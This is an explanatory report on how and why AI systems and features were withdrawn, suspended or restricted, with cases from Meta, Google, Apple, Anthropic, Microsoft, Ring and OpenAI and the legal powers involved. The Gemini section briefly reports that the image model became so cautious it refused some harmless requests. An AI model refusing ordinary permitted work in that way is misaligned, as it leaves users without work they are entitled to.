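# Withdrawal and suspension of AI systems after public complaints, boycotts and legal orders

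## What counts as withdrawal, and who can require it

Companies and governments sometimes switch off an AI system that people already use, or limit who may use it and for what. They can do this in response to public complaints, customers leaving for a rival, or an order from a court, regulator or ministry. The systems include image generators, chatbots, driverless taxis, police facial recognition and software that scores people for public benefits. Some came back within days, while others have stayed off for years.

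Withdrawals range from a company's own choice to compliance with a government directive, and two events in the summer of 2026 stand near the ends of that range. On 10 July Meta removed an option that let people generate images from other users' public Instagram accounts, three days after launching it. An update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) attributed the decision to feedback and mentioned no order. *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) reported days of objections from users, the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On 12 June the AI company Anthropic received a US government directive about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and disabled both for every customer that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company disagreed with the directive but complied.

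Most cases fall somewhere between these two, and comparing them requires fixed terms.

### Terms

A withdrawal takes an AI system or feature out of use with no announced plan to bring it back. A suspension takes it out of use for a time, or until stated conditions are met. A restriction keeps the system running but limits who may use it, where, or for what purposes. On the first day, a user cannot tell a withdrawal from a suspension because both produce the same error message; the difference lies in what the company or authority has announced. A case can change category when a company reverses itself or leaves a temporary measure in place.

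A moratorium is a declared pause on selling or using a technology, with or without an end date. It usually covers a whole kind of technology, such as facial recognition, while a suspension covers a particular product. A company can declare a moratorium on its own sales, and a city council or parliament can impose one on others.

Cases also differ in how much the company withdraws. Meta removed one feature but kept the image model behind it. Anthropic's service stayed up when it removed two models, and the developer Willison (2026) published a log in which the error message for Fable 5 included an instruction to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. When a company withdraws a whole service, such as by taking its driverless taxis off the road, it offers users nothing in its place. The geographically narrowest withdrawals cut off access in one country, usually through a geoblock, a filter that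 blocks visitors with internet addresses in that country. The service remains available elsewhere, and people inside the country can often get round the block with a VPN, software that disguises their location.

Removing a model can have wider effects than removing a feature, because other companies build models into their own products. After the June directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig published *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which advised clients to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for anything that still called the two models, including under an alias or as a fallback. Some people who lose a model this way may never have known they were using it.

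### From voluntary to compelled

A voluntary withdrawal is a withdrawal or suspension that a company makes when no authority has ordered or formally requested it. The company may still be under pressure, as Meta was. A compelled withdrawal is any withdrawal, suspension or restriction required by a binding order from a court, regulator or government. A requested pause falls between the two. The company makes it at a regulator's request, or under threat of an order, before any binding order exists. A restriction short of a full stop also counts as a requested pause if it is made on request. For example, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Washington asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

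Many cases fall in the middle of the scale, between voluntary and compelled, largely because regulators seldom start with an order. They first ask for information, raise concerns and publish provisional views, and each step gives the company warning and a chance to change its product. An investigation of the social network X by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, followed this course in part. Ofcom opened the case on 12 January 2026 after reports that people were using X's chatbot, Grok, to make and share intimate images of others. In the evidence, it also found that accounts that had passed no age check could, in certain circumstances, open pornography behind X's age gates. X changed the gates immediately after Ofcom told it about this separate fault. No authority had compelled the change, though few people would call it voluntary. Ofcom then set that part of the case aside without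 a finding, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

Early action by a company can also remove the legal ground for an order, as a UK case that did not involve AI shows. In May 2026 Ofcom found the provider of an online suicide forum in breach of UK law, fined it £950,000 and warned that it was preparing to ask a court to block the site. The provider then closed the main remaining gap in its geoblock. In July Ofcom (2026) announced that it could no longer apply for the block, because the law requires a continuing breach, and neither the harm the site could do nor the unpaid fine was enough by itself. Ofcom had considered a conditional order that would take effect automatically if the geoblock came down, but concluded that the law provides no way to get one. A company that complies at the last moment can therefore avoid an order and remain able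 to reverse its decision, with only the regulator's monitoring and the prospect of a new case to discourage it.

Whether a withdrawal counts as voluntary depends on whether an order existed when the system was switched off. If a company pulls a feature and a regulator issues an order a week later, the removal is still voluntary and the order is a separate event. This rule is workable, but it probably overstates how many withdrawals are voluntary, because officials can pressure a company in a private phone call that leaves no public record.

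A suspension can also be broader than the order that prompted it. The June directive concerned only foreign nationals, and the policy project CADE pointed out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* that it did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It makes sense to treat the whole suspension as compelled, even though the government had asked for less, because Anthropic saw no narrower way to comply.

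An interim order is a binding order that a court or authority makes before it decides the full case. A conditional restoration returns a system to service on terms set by the authority that stopped it, usually with a threat to stop it again.

### The legal powers

No single body of law governs switching off AI systems. Authorities use whatever powers they have, most of which were written for other purposes.

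Several of the earlier orders in Europe were based on data protection law. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a national data protection authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing of personal data. Such a ban does not cover the software itself, but a chatbot cannot serve users if it may not process their data. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

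The EU AI Act uses some of the same words in narrower senses. Under Article 3, "withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. "Recall" means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system already supplied to deployers, the organisations that use it. A recall under the Act is closer to a withdrawal as defined above. The distinction nearly disappears for a chatbot that runs on its maker's own servers, because closing access both keeps the system from new users and disables it for existing ones.

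When authorities can use these powers depends on which rule a system breaks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, hiring and migration control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, an authority cannot base a withdrawal on a breach of those obligations. The amendments left the Act's transparency duties largely unchanged. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists the full enforcement and investigation powers of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, among the provisions that took effect on 2 August 2026.

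The AI Office has sole charge of two groups of systems, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, which include most well-known chatbots. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 give the office the powers of a national market surveillance authority over both groups, and mention decisions to withdraw or recall a system. The office can also make a company's commitments binding. If a national authority asks it to act, the office has four months to agree or explain its refusal.

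The same amendments added two prohibited practices: AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The ban on supply covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems for which it is a foreseeable and repeatable result and that lack adequate safeguards. A general image generator banned for lacking safeguards could become lawful again once it has them, so the rule may lead to more suspensions than permanent withdrawals.

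In the United Kingdom, the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom ask a court for orders that restrict a service through other companies. A service restriction order applies to businesses that support the service, such as payment firms, search engines and advertising networks. If that does not, or probably would not, prevent significant harm, an access restriction order can require internet providers and app stores to impede access. Both orders must have an expiry date or a fixed period, and the court must confine their effects to UK users as far as possible. Part 7 of the Act also lets Ofcom seek interim versions when a failure is likely but not yet established. The orders can be used only against services that the Act regulates. They do not require the AI company to change anything, and they cannot close a service worldwide.

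US export controls let the government require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export (a "deemed export"), and the June directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. These controls depend on knowing who the recipient is, which is manageable for a shipment of machine parts but very hard for a chatbot open to the public.

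In a procurement exclusion, a government tells its agencies, and sometimes their contractors, to stop buying or using a product, while everyone else remains free to use it. For example, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems on grounds of supply-chain risk.

Operating permits matter most for machines on public roads. In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to sell rides in them. An agency can end lawful operation at once by suspending a permit, without going to court, and the company must satisfy the agency before it can resume.

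A civil injunction is a court order requiring a party in a lawsuit to do something or stop doing it. Individuals, campaign groups and competitors can ask for one without waiting for a regulator to act. Courts can grant an interim injunction while a case is pending. In deciding whether to do so, a US federal court considers the claimant's chances of winning, the risk of irreparable harm, the balance of hardship between the parties and the public interest. A company that disobeys an injunction risks penalties for contempt or, in some European countries, having to pay a fixed sum for each day of delay.

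### Counting duration

Duration means the number of days from when use stopped or became limited to when substantially the same use was possible again. It is based on what users could do, so it may differ from the dates on the legal documents. The June directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time, and Willison, whose script was sending Fable 5 a message every minute, lost access at 9:59pm. A gap of four and a half hours makes no difference to a count in days, but the gap could matter a good deal under an order with a later compliance deadline. The government lifted its controls on 30 June and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, so the duration is 19 days.

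A partial return does not end a withdrawal, but its date is recorded separately, along with who regained access. For example, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, but its withdrawal is counted until 1 July, when Anthropic announced that access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was restored. The end date is less certain for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because a day earlier Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to other partners.

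The word "substantially" leaves room for judgement. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often than before, and customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Neither difference seems large enough to extend the withdrawal period for the general public, though a business that depended on one of those clouds had an outage longer than 19 days.

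For a restriction still in force, only a minimum duration is known, up to the date it was last checked. Any comparison of durations must still include it. If one restriction ended after 10 days, another ended after 20, and a third is still in force after 1,000, averaging only the two finished cases gives 15 days, which badly understates how long such measures last. The median of all three is 20 days, however long the third continues. For the same reason, a withdrawal with no expected return counts as open-ended. The three days in Meta's case are the time the feature was available before the company removed it, not the length of the withdrawal.

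Sometimes a system never returns, but a successor does the same job under another name or on another legal basis. The original still counts as withdrawn. The successor's start date is listed beside it because the people whom the tool scores or scans may notice no change.

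## Features that companies removed without an order: Meta, Google and Apple

Between February 2024 and July 2026, Meta and Apple each switched off part of an AI product after complaints, and Google did so twice. None of them cited an order or a regulator's request, so all four cases count as voluntary. The two older features came back in changed form, but neither of the two switched off in summer 2026 is confirmed to have returned.

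### Meta: pictures drawn from public Instagram accounts

Muse Image is an image generator inside Meta's assistant, Meta AI. When it launched on 7 July 2026, users could type an @ sign and the name of a public Instagram account to generate a new picture from that account's photos. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that the option covered any adult's public account unless the owner had turned it off, and that the person pictured received no notice. Opting out did not affect pictures that other people had already made. PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026) reported that some users who looked for the opt-out setting on launch day could not find it.

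Most of the objections concerned consent. The campaign group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to get each person's agreement first and let them set terms and monitor use. On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA posted instructions for opting out and recommended that all Instagram users, not just its members, follow them. The actor Hannah Einbinder gave similar advice, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

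Meta first defended the tool by pointing to protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections did not address the complaint about consent, since a harmless picture also uses someone's face without permission. Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was hearing a lot of feedback and considering its next steps. When Meta removed the feature on 10 July, it said it had meant to offer a creative tool and give people control over their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". It did not say whether the default setting had been the mistake.

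The rest of Muse Image stayed available, including photo editing, more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories and, in some countries, image generation in WhatsApp chats. Meta also kept its plan to offer the model to advertisers within weeks. As of 27 July, Meta's launch post contained no plan for a corrected version, so the removal counts as a withdrawal.

### Google Earth: invented scenes over real places

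Three weeks later, Google reversed itself even faster. On 30 July 2026, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) invited web users worldwide to zoom in on a place, click "create image" and describe what they wanted to see. Google's image model, Nano Banana 2, then altered the overhead view to match. Horowitz, a product manager, suggested showing Pompeii as it looked in AD 78 or filling an empty lot in Tokyo with shops.

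The objections came largely from people who use Google Earth to check whether pictures of wars and disasters are genuine. Henk van Ess, who investigates events using publicly available material, asked the tool for pictures of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. He told NPR that it refused none of them (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR easily made pictures of a flooded US Capitol and of fires on Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat said satellite pictures had been fairly reliable evidence because they were hard to fake.

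The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* was another early criticism of the feature. In an article for Tech Policy Press, anlen and Gregory (2026) argued that Google had briefly changed a source of evidence that journalists, human rights investigators and courts rely on.

Google at first defended the feature, telling critics that it took misinformation seriously, blocked images on harmful topics and marked every picture with SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect. The tests by van Ess and NPR suggest that the blocking was weak. Google announced a pause within hours, The National (2026) reported. In a new statement, it acknowledged that people were sharing screenshots of images that appeared to break its rules, and promised "stronger guardrails". Google also stressed that the generated pictures had never appeared in other people's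 main Google Earth view, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026).

Accounts of the original safeguards differ. According to Google's help page *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, every picture carried a visible and an invisible watermark, and users could save pictures only inside their own Google Earth projects. Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, reported that the watermarks were only digital, so viewers would not notice them. Users could get around the limit on saving by taking a screenshot.

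Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong that making fakes detectable is not a full solution. Black's research on chatbots has found that ordinary disclaimers often fail to stop people from following bad advice, though research on text supports the point about satellite pictures only indirectly. Hong also described SynthID as Google's way of meeting the EU AI Act's requirement that AI-made media be detectable. By that account, the feature Google removed already complied with the rule most relevant to it.

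Google Earth's ordinary imagery and Nano Banana in Google's chatbot, Gemini, both remained available, so people could still make such fakes with a little more work. Godin pointed to a fake picture of damage to an American base in Bahrain that circulated early in the US-Israel war with Iran, before the Earth feature existed. Its maker appeared to have combined Google Earth images with Google's AI.

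This counts as a suspension because Google promised guardrails, though it did not commit to a date. Google did not immediately answer when Hong asked whether the feature would return. It had not listed a return in its Google Earth release notes by 30 November 2026, 122 days after the rollback. This is weak evidence, because the notes did not list the July launch either.

### Gemini: pictures of people

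Google had made a similar promise in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's ability to draw people. The company had added image generation to the chatbot about three weeks earlier, and users then found that it gave historical figures the wrong race. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The New York Post put the story on its cover and House Republicans took it up, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*. On 22 February Google stopped the pictures of people but kept the rest of the chatbot running, including image generation for other subjects.

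Google attributed the results to two technical faults. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at the company, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want players of a single ethnicity. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Raghavan described an error of calibration, whereas critics saw political bias. The two accounts overlap more than either side acknowledged, since Google intended the variety but misjudged where to apply it.

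Google's forecasts of the feature's return were too optimistic. A spokesman told Platformer that an improved version would come "soon". On 26 February Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more careful, promising in a note to staff to keep working "for however long it takes" (Allyn, 2024).

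Google took 188 days to announce that Gemini would generate images of people again. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement to 28 August. The feature returned over the following days, at first only for paying subscribers and starting in English. In October, Google opened its new image model to everyone but let only subscribers generate pictures of people, according to PhoneArena's *All Gemini users around the world get access to Imagen 3*.

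9to5Google reported that Google extended the feature to its office software early in 2025 and set 1 March as the target for the Gemini app. Li checked several accounts and found that free users began to get it around then (*Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*). The suspension therefore lasted about a year for the general public.

The restored feature used the Imagen 3 model instead of Imagen 2. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad results. It ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Raghavan had already listed depictions of real people among the things the first version was meant to avoid. The announcement did not mention historical accuracy, so outsiders had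 to try the tool to learn whether Google had fixed the original fault.

### Apple: summaries of news alerts

Apple's notification summaries, available on recent iPhones from iOS 18.1, used AI to condense several alerts into a sentence. Some summaries were false and appeared under the BBC's logo. One said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) listed two more false summaries, which said that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet been played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

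The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024. Later that month, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to drop the news summaries, according to Cult of Mac. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond to the BBC until January, when it offered only an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics said this did not go far enough. Readers could choose whether to use the summaries, but that did little to help the BBC, whose logo had appeared above a false headline.

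On 16 January 2025 Apple disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3. The change reached testers first, and Apple usually releases such updates to all users several weeks after testing starts, according to AP. Summaries remained available for other kinds of app, and users could now turn them off for a single app from the lock screen, according to Silicon Republic. Apple told reporters that it was working on improvements for a future update, according to Saudi Gazette's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025).

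The news summaries returned on 22 July 2025 in the fourth developer test version of iOS 26, according to AppleInsider. That was 187 days after Apple disabled them in the earlier test version. Ordinary users got them back when Apple released the finished iOS 26 in September, about eight months after the January decision.

Apple began asking users during setup whether they wanted summaries for news and entertainment apps. Those who accepted saw a bright red warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning, and they could report problems, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. A separate line also identified the news summaries as the work of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features.

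None of these changes makes a summary more accurate. Apple may also have improved the underlying model, but users could see only a stronger version of the labelling that critics had found inadequate in January. In *AI summaries reactivated*, the German technology site heise online asked whether the new summaries were any better and called some of them strange.

### Why some removals were quick

| Feature | Time in use before the company stopped it | Fix announced? | First return | Days to first return |
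|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instagram @-mentions | 3 days | No | None announced by 27 July 2026 | Open-ended |
| Google Earth image generation | 1 day | Yes | None listed by 30 November 2026 | At least 122 |
| Gemini's pictures of people | About 3 weeks | Yes | 28 August 2024, for subscribers | 188 |
| Apple's news summaries | About 11 weeks | Yes | 22 July 2025, for software testers | 187 |

Such removals may be quick because companies readily give up a feature that is new, separable from the rest of the product and not earning much. The four cases best support the point about newness. Google dropped the Earth tool after a day and Meta dropped its @-mentions after three, while Apple, whose feature was the oldest, took about a month from the BBC's complaint. A new feature has few users who would miss it, whereas GPT-4o had a devoted following by the time OpenAI retired it.

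The features differed in more than age. Meta and Google could close an option on their own servers, whereas Apple used a software update. This explains some of Apple's delay, but not why it left the BBC without an answer for weeks or why it first chose to add a label. The faults also differed in how easily critics could show them, which may have mattered as much as the age of the feature. Anyone with a browser could produce a fake disaster in Google Earth within minutes and post it, while a false news summary depended on which alerts happened to arrive together.

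In all four cases, the company could stop the part that drew complaints and leave the main product running. This helps explain what the companies cut, but because it was true of every case, it doesn't explain why they took anywhere from one day to a month to act. Gemini's cut was probably the biggest loss, because people are such a common subject for pictures.

None of the companies gave revenue for the feature it removed, so there is little evidence on whether they acted because little money was at stake. Meta's decision fits that explanation, because everyday use of Muse Image was free and the company dropped the tagging while keeping its plans for advertisers. Gemini fits less well. Google restored pictures of people for paying customers about six months before it did so for free users, which suggests that it saw some commercial value in them. Apple's summaries earned nothing directly,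 but 9to5Mac noted that they were among the flagship features of Apple Intelligence, and Apple may have been reluctant to admit a failure there.

All four cases also ended in removal, so they cannot show how often companies keep a new, minor feature despite similar complaints. A proper test would also need cases in which the company kept the feature.

### Whether a promised fix leads to a return

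Google and Apple announced work on a fix in three of these four cases, and two of those features have returned. Meta announced no such work, and its feature has no known return. This is consistent with an announced fix predicting a return, but four cases are too few to establish that. It is also too early to count the Google Earth suspension as a counterexample, because the two earlier features took just over six months to return to any users, and the Earth tool would not have been suspended for that long until early February 2027.

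Companies' promises of a fix have been a poor guide to when a feature would return and what would change. Hassabis predicted a few weeks, but Google took six months to restore the feature for subscribers and about a year for everyone else. Google replaced the model behind Gemini's pictures, while Apple's visible changes were mostly warnings and choices for users.

Whether a company brings a feature back may depend more on the kind of objection than on its promise to do so. Gemini's critics complained about wrong pictures and Apple's about wrong headlines, and a company can at least claim to have reduced such errors. A stricter filter could also address some of the complaints about Google Earth by refusing to generate bomb craters and burning oil terminals. But van Ess also argued that an official could now dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI because everyone knows the tool exists.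 No filter would address that objection, and it would apply again if Google brought the tool back.

CAA had already asked Meta to use a person's photos only after that person agreed. Meta could have kept the feature and changed the default to do this. It may have judged that too few people would opt in for the feature to be worth running, but it has not explained the choice.

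## Boycotts and user campaigns: Microsoft, Ring and ChatGPT

People could complain to Meta, Google and Apple without giving anything up, but people who join a boycott have to stop buying or using a product until the company makes the change they want. The effect of a boycott depends on whether people left, whether the company made the change, and whether it did so because they left.

In the cases below, from April 2025 to early 2026, companies made concessions within days or weeks, and none cited a legal order. The evidence that users left is patchy, and it does not show in any case that the company conceded because of departures rather than bad press, unhappy employees or complaints.

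### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper had investigated with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The unit kept the recordings in a closed-off part of Azure and used AI to analyse the audio, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Amnesty International put the number of calls in the millions.

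Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review of the allegations and brought in the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and emails but did not open the customer's files. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* mentions the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

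Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit, list the services or give the number of subscriptions. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region continued. Amnesty International noted that, by Microsoft's own account, the company also still supplied the ministry with other products, some for military purposes. The cut-off counts as a restriction because all other Azure customers could still use the same services.

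There is little sign that customers left. Campaigners had called for a boycott, and employees and activists had spoken out against the military's use of Azure. But Smith's memo contains no figure for lost business and no mention of a boycott or protests. Smith thanked The Guardian because its reporters had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not look up itself without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

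Microsoft looks better if it acted on evidence rather than gave in to pressure, but the timing partly supports that explanation. Press reports on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology went back to January 2025, according to *בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל* (פיאלקוב, 2026), and Microsoft had answered such concerns with a public statement in May. The controversy was more than six months old when The Guardian made the August allegation, which was specific enough to check against the terms of service.

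Employees probably mattered too. Smith addressed the memo to them, acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject and mentioned a recent staff meeting where it had come up. אדלסון (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*, reported for the Israeli news site ynet that in June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on contracts with security bodies around the world and new channels for employees to report concerns. The new channels suggest that Microsoft considered its staff relevant to the affair.

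Smith set no date or condition for restoring the services. In October 2026, more than a year later, the restriction was reportedly complicating a US prosecution. The defendant, Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, is accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023 and has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that are part of the evidence, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*.

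### Ring and Flock

Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, changed a planned integration rather than an existing product. In October 2025, it announced that it would link its Community Requests feature, which police use to ask residents for footage, to Flock Safety's systems. Flock sells police software that reads licence plates, records where and when each car passed, and alerts officers when a plate matches a watch list.

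Opposition grew over the winter because of Flock's reported dealings with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Flock had reportedly let ICE and other federal agencies use its camera network, and influencers claimed that Ring was giving ICE a direct link, according to Slashdot's *Ring Cancels Its Partnership With Flock Safety After Surveillance Backlash* (2026). A 30-second Ring advert about a lost dog, shown during the Super Bowl in February 2026, then set off a much wider backlash over surveillance, according to the AP report in Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). Ring and Flock cancelled their partnership on 12 February.

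Most of the evidence that customers left Ring comes from social media posts by people who said they were throwing their devices away. Even if every post was true, those people had already paid for the hardware, so Ring stood to lose mostly subscription fees and future sales.

The parties disagree about why the plan ended. Ring (2026) said a review had found that the work would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and did not mention the advert. Flock Safety came closer to conceding that public opinion had mattered. In *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026), it said it had based the decision on months of discussion with customers, public officials and communities, though it called the outcome a pause in one sentence and a cancellation in another. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had pressed Ring over privacy for years, credited both that pressure and the public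 backlash.

Ring's explanation is hard to accept as complete, because the plan had been in place for four months and ended within days of the advert. But it could still be true. When the public is hostile to a project, the company must spend more on safeguards, legal advice and persuading customers, so a link that seemed worth building in October may no longer have seemed worthwhile in February.

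Ring also gave up very little. The link with Flock had never gone live and no customer's video had passed through it, so the cancellation isn't a withdrawal and has no duration. Ring kept Community Requests and stressed that taking part was voluntary, according to Android Authority's *Ring cancels controversial integration after major user backlash and privacy concerns* (2026). The advert had shown Ring's own technology, not Flock's.

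Flock may have lost more than Ring. Fortune (2026) reported in March that cities were ending their contracts with Flock, and that the advert had made many people wary of its camera network. These cancellations are better evidence of lost customers than anything available for Ring. But opposition to Flock predated the advert, and a city council may have several reasons for ending a contract.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon agreement

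QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, began over donations to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports Donald Trump. Public records show that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave the group $12.5 million. The organisers later also objected to OpenAI's work for federal agencies, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

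QuitGPT grew much faster after 27 February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work at the Defense Department. The deal came hours after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in a dispute over military use of its chatbot, Claude. The campaign's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the news, its operator told Axios (*Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

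#### How many people left

QuitGPT's own totals rose steeply, but what they counted also changed. In February it reported more than 17,000 pledges from people who had cancelled or intended to. By early March it claimed that over 1.5 million people had "taken action", which could mean cancelling a subscription, sharing a boycott message or signing up on the campaign's website (Farrant, 2026). The next total, more than 2.5 million, also included people who had only shared the news, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. psstpsst later wrote in *Raving Against the Machine* that over four million people had been moved to cancel subscriptions, a much stronger claim than the campaign's earlier definitions support.

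Even if all 2.5 million people counted by the campaign stopped using ChatGPT, they would make up less than 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users. The share among paying subscribers could be larger, but the campaign's totals do not list them separately.

Better evidence comes from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, whose estimates Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, set out:

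| Measure (United States unless stated) | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT app uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% on the previous day |
| ChatGPT app uninstalls, daily average from 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% on the previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT app downloads, 28 February | Down 13% on the previous day |
| Daily users of the ChatGPT app, 28 February | Down 13% on the previous day |
| Daily users of the ChatGPT app, 1 March | Down 2% on the previous week |
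| Visits to ChatGPT's website, 1 March | Down 17% on the previous week |
| Daily users of the ChatGPT app worldwide, 2 March | Up 3% on the previous day |
| Claude app downloads, 28 February | Up 51% on the previous day |

The 295% figure that made the headlines cannot be converted into a number of people, because Lee did not give the number of uninstalls. Deleting an app also does not cancel a subscription. The 13% drop in daily users overstates the decline because 28 February was a Saturday. Compared with the previous week, which removes most of the weekend effect, app use was down only 2%. Website visits fell much further on the same kind of comparison, so the weekend alone does not explain the decline.

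Claude gained users in the same days. It reached the top of Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Some of those new users may simply have added a second chatbot. Fortune (2026) had reported in early February, before the Pentagon deal, that one in five AI users already used several apps and that ChatGPT was losing consumer market share to Google's Gemini. Lee also mentioned a new Claude feature for importing memory, which may have made switching easier. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

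Uninstalls were still 413% above the previous year's level in March, according to techyes' *Openai chatgpt downloads slow down ipo*, and 132% above it in April, as Futurism also reported. But ChatGPT had many more users by then, which would increase uninstalls even if nobody was angry. Its monthly users kept growing, although growth slowed from 168% in January to 78% in April. If the April figures for users and uninstalls cover the same population, uninstalls per user rose by about 30% over the year.

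#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI kept the contract and added two clauses. The original wording, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allowed the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI published the new clauses on 2 March, three days after the deal. The first bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, and the second specifies that this includes deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data bought from commercial sources.

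The second clause matters most because US agencies can buy location records and similar data from brokers. SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that the first version mentioned only "private information", which left purchased data outside the limit. OpenAI also reported an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the two clauses it published do not contain that assurance.

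Both clauses are open to dispute because they apply to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Whether they cover a search that happens to include Americans could depend heavily on how the department describes the search's purpose. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's changing explanations that week had only raised more questions about how far it would go to satisfy the government.

#### Whether the boycott caused the change

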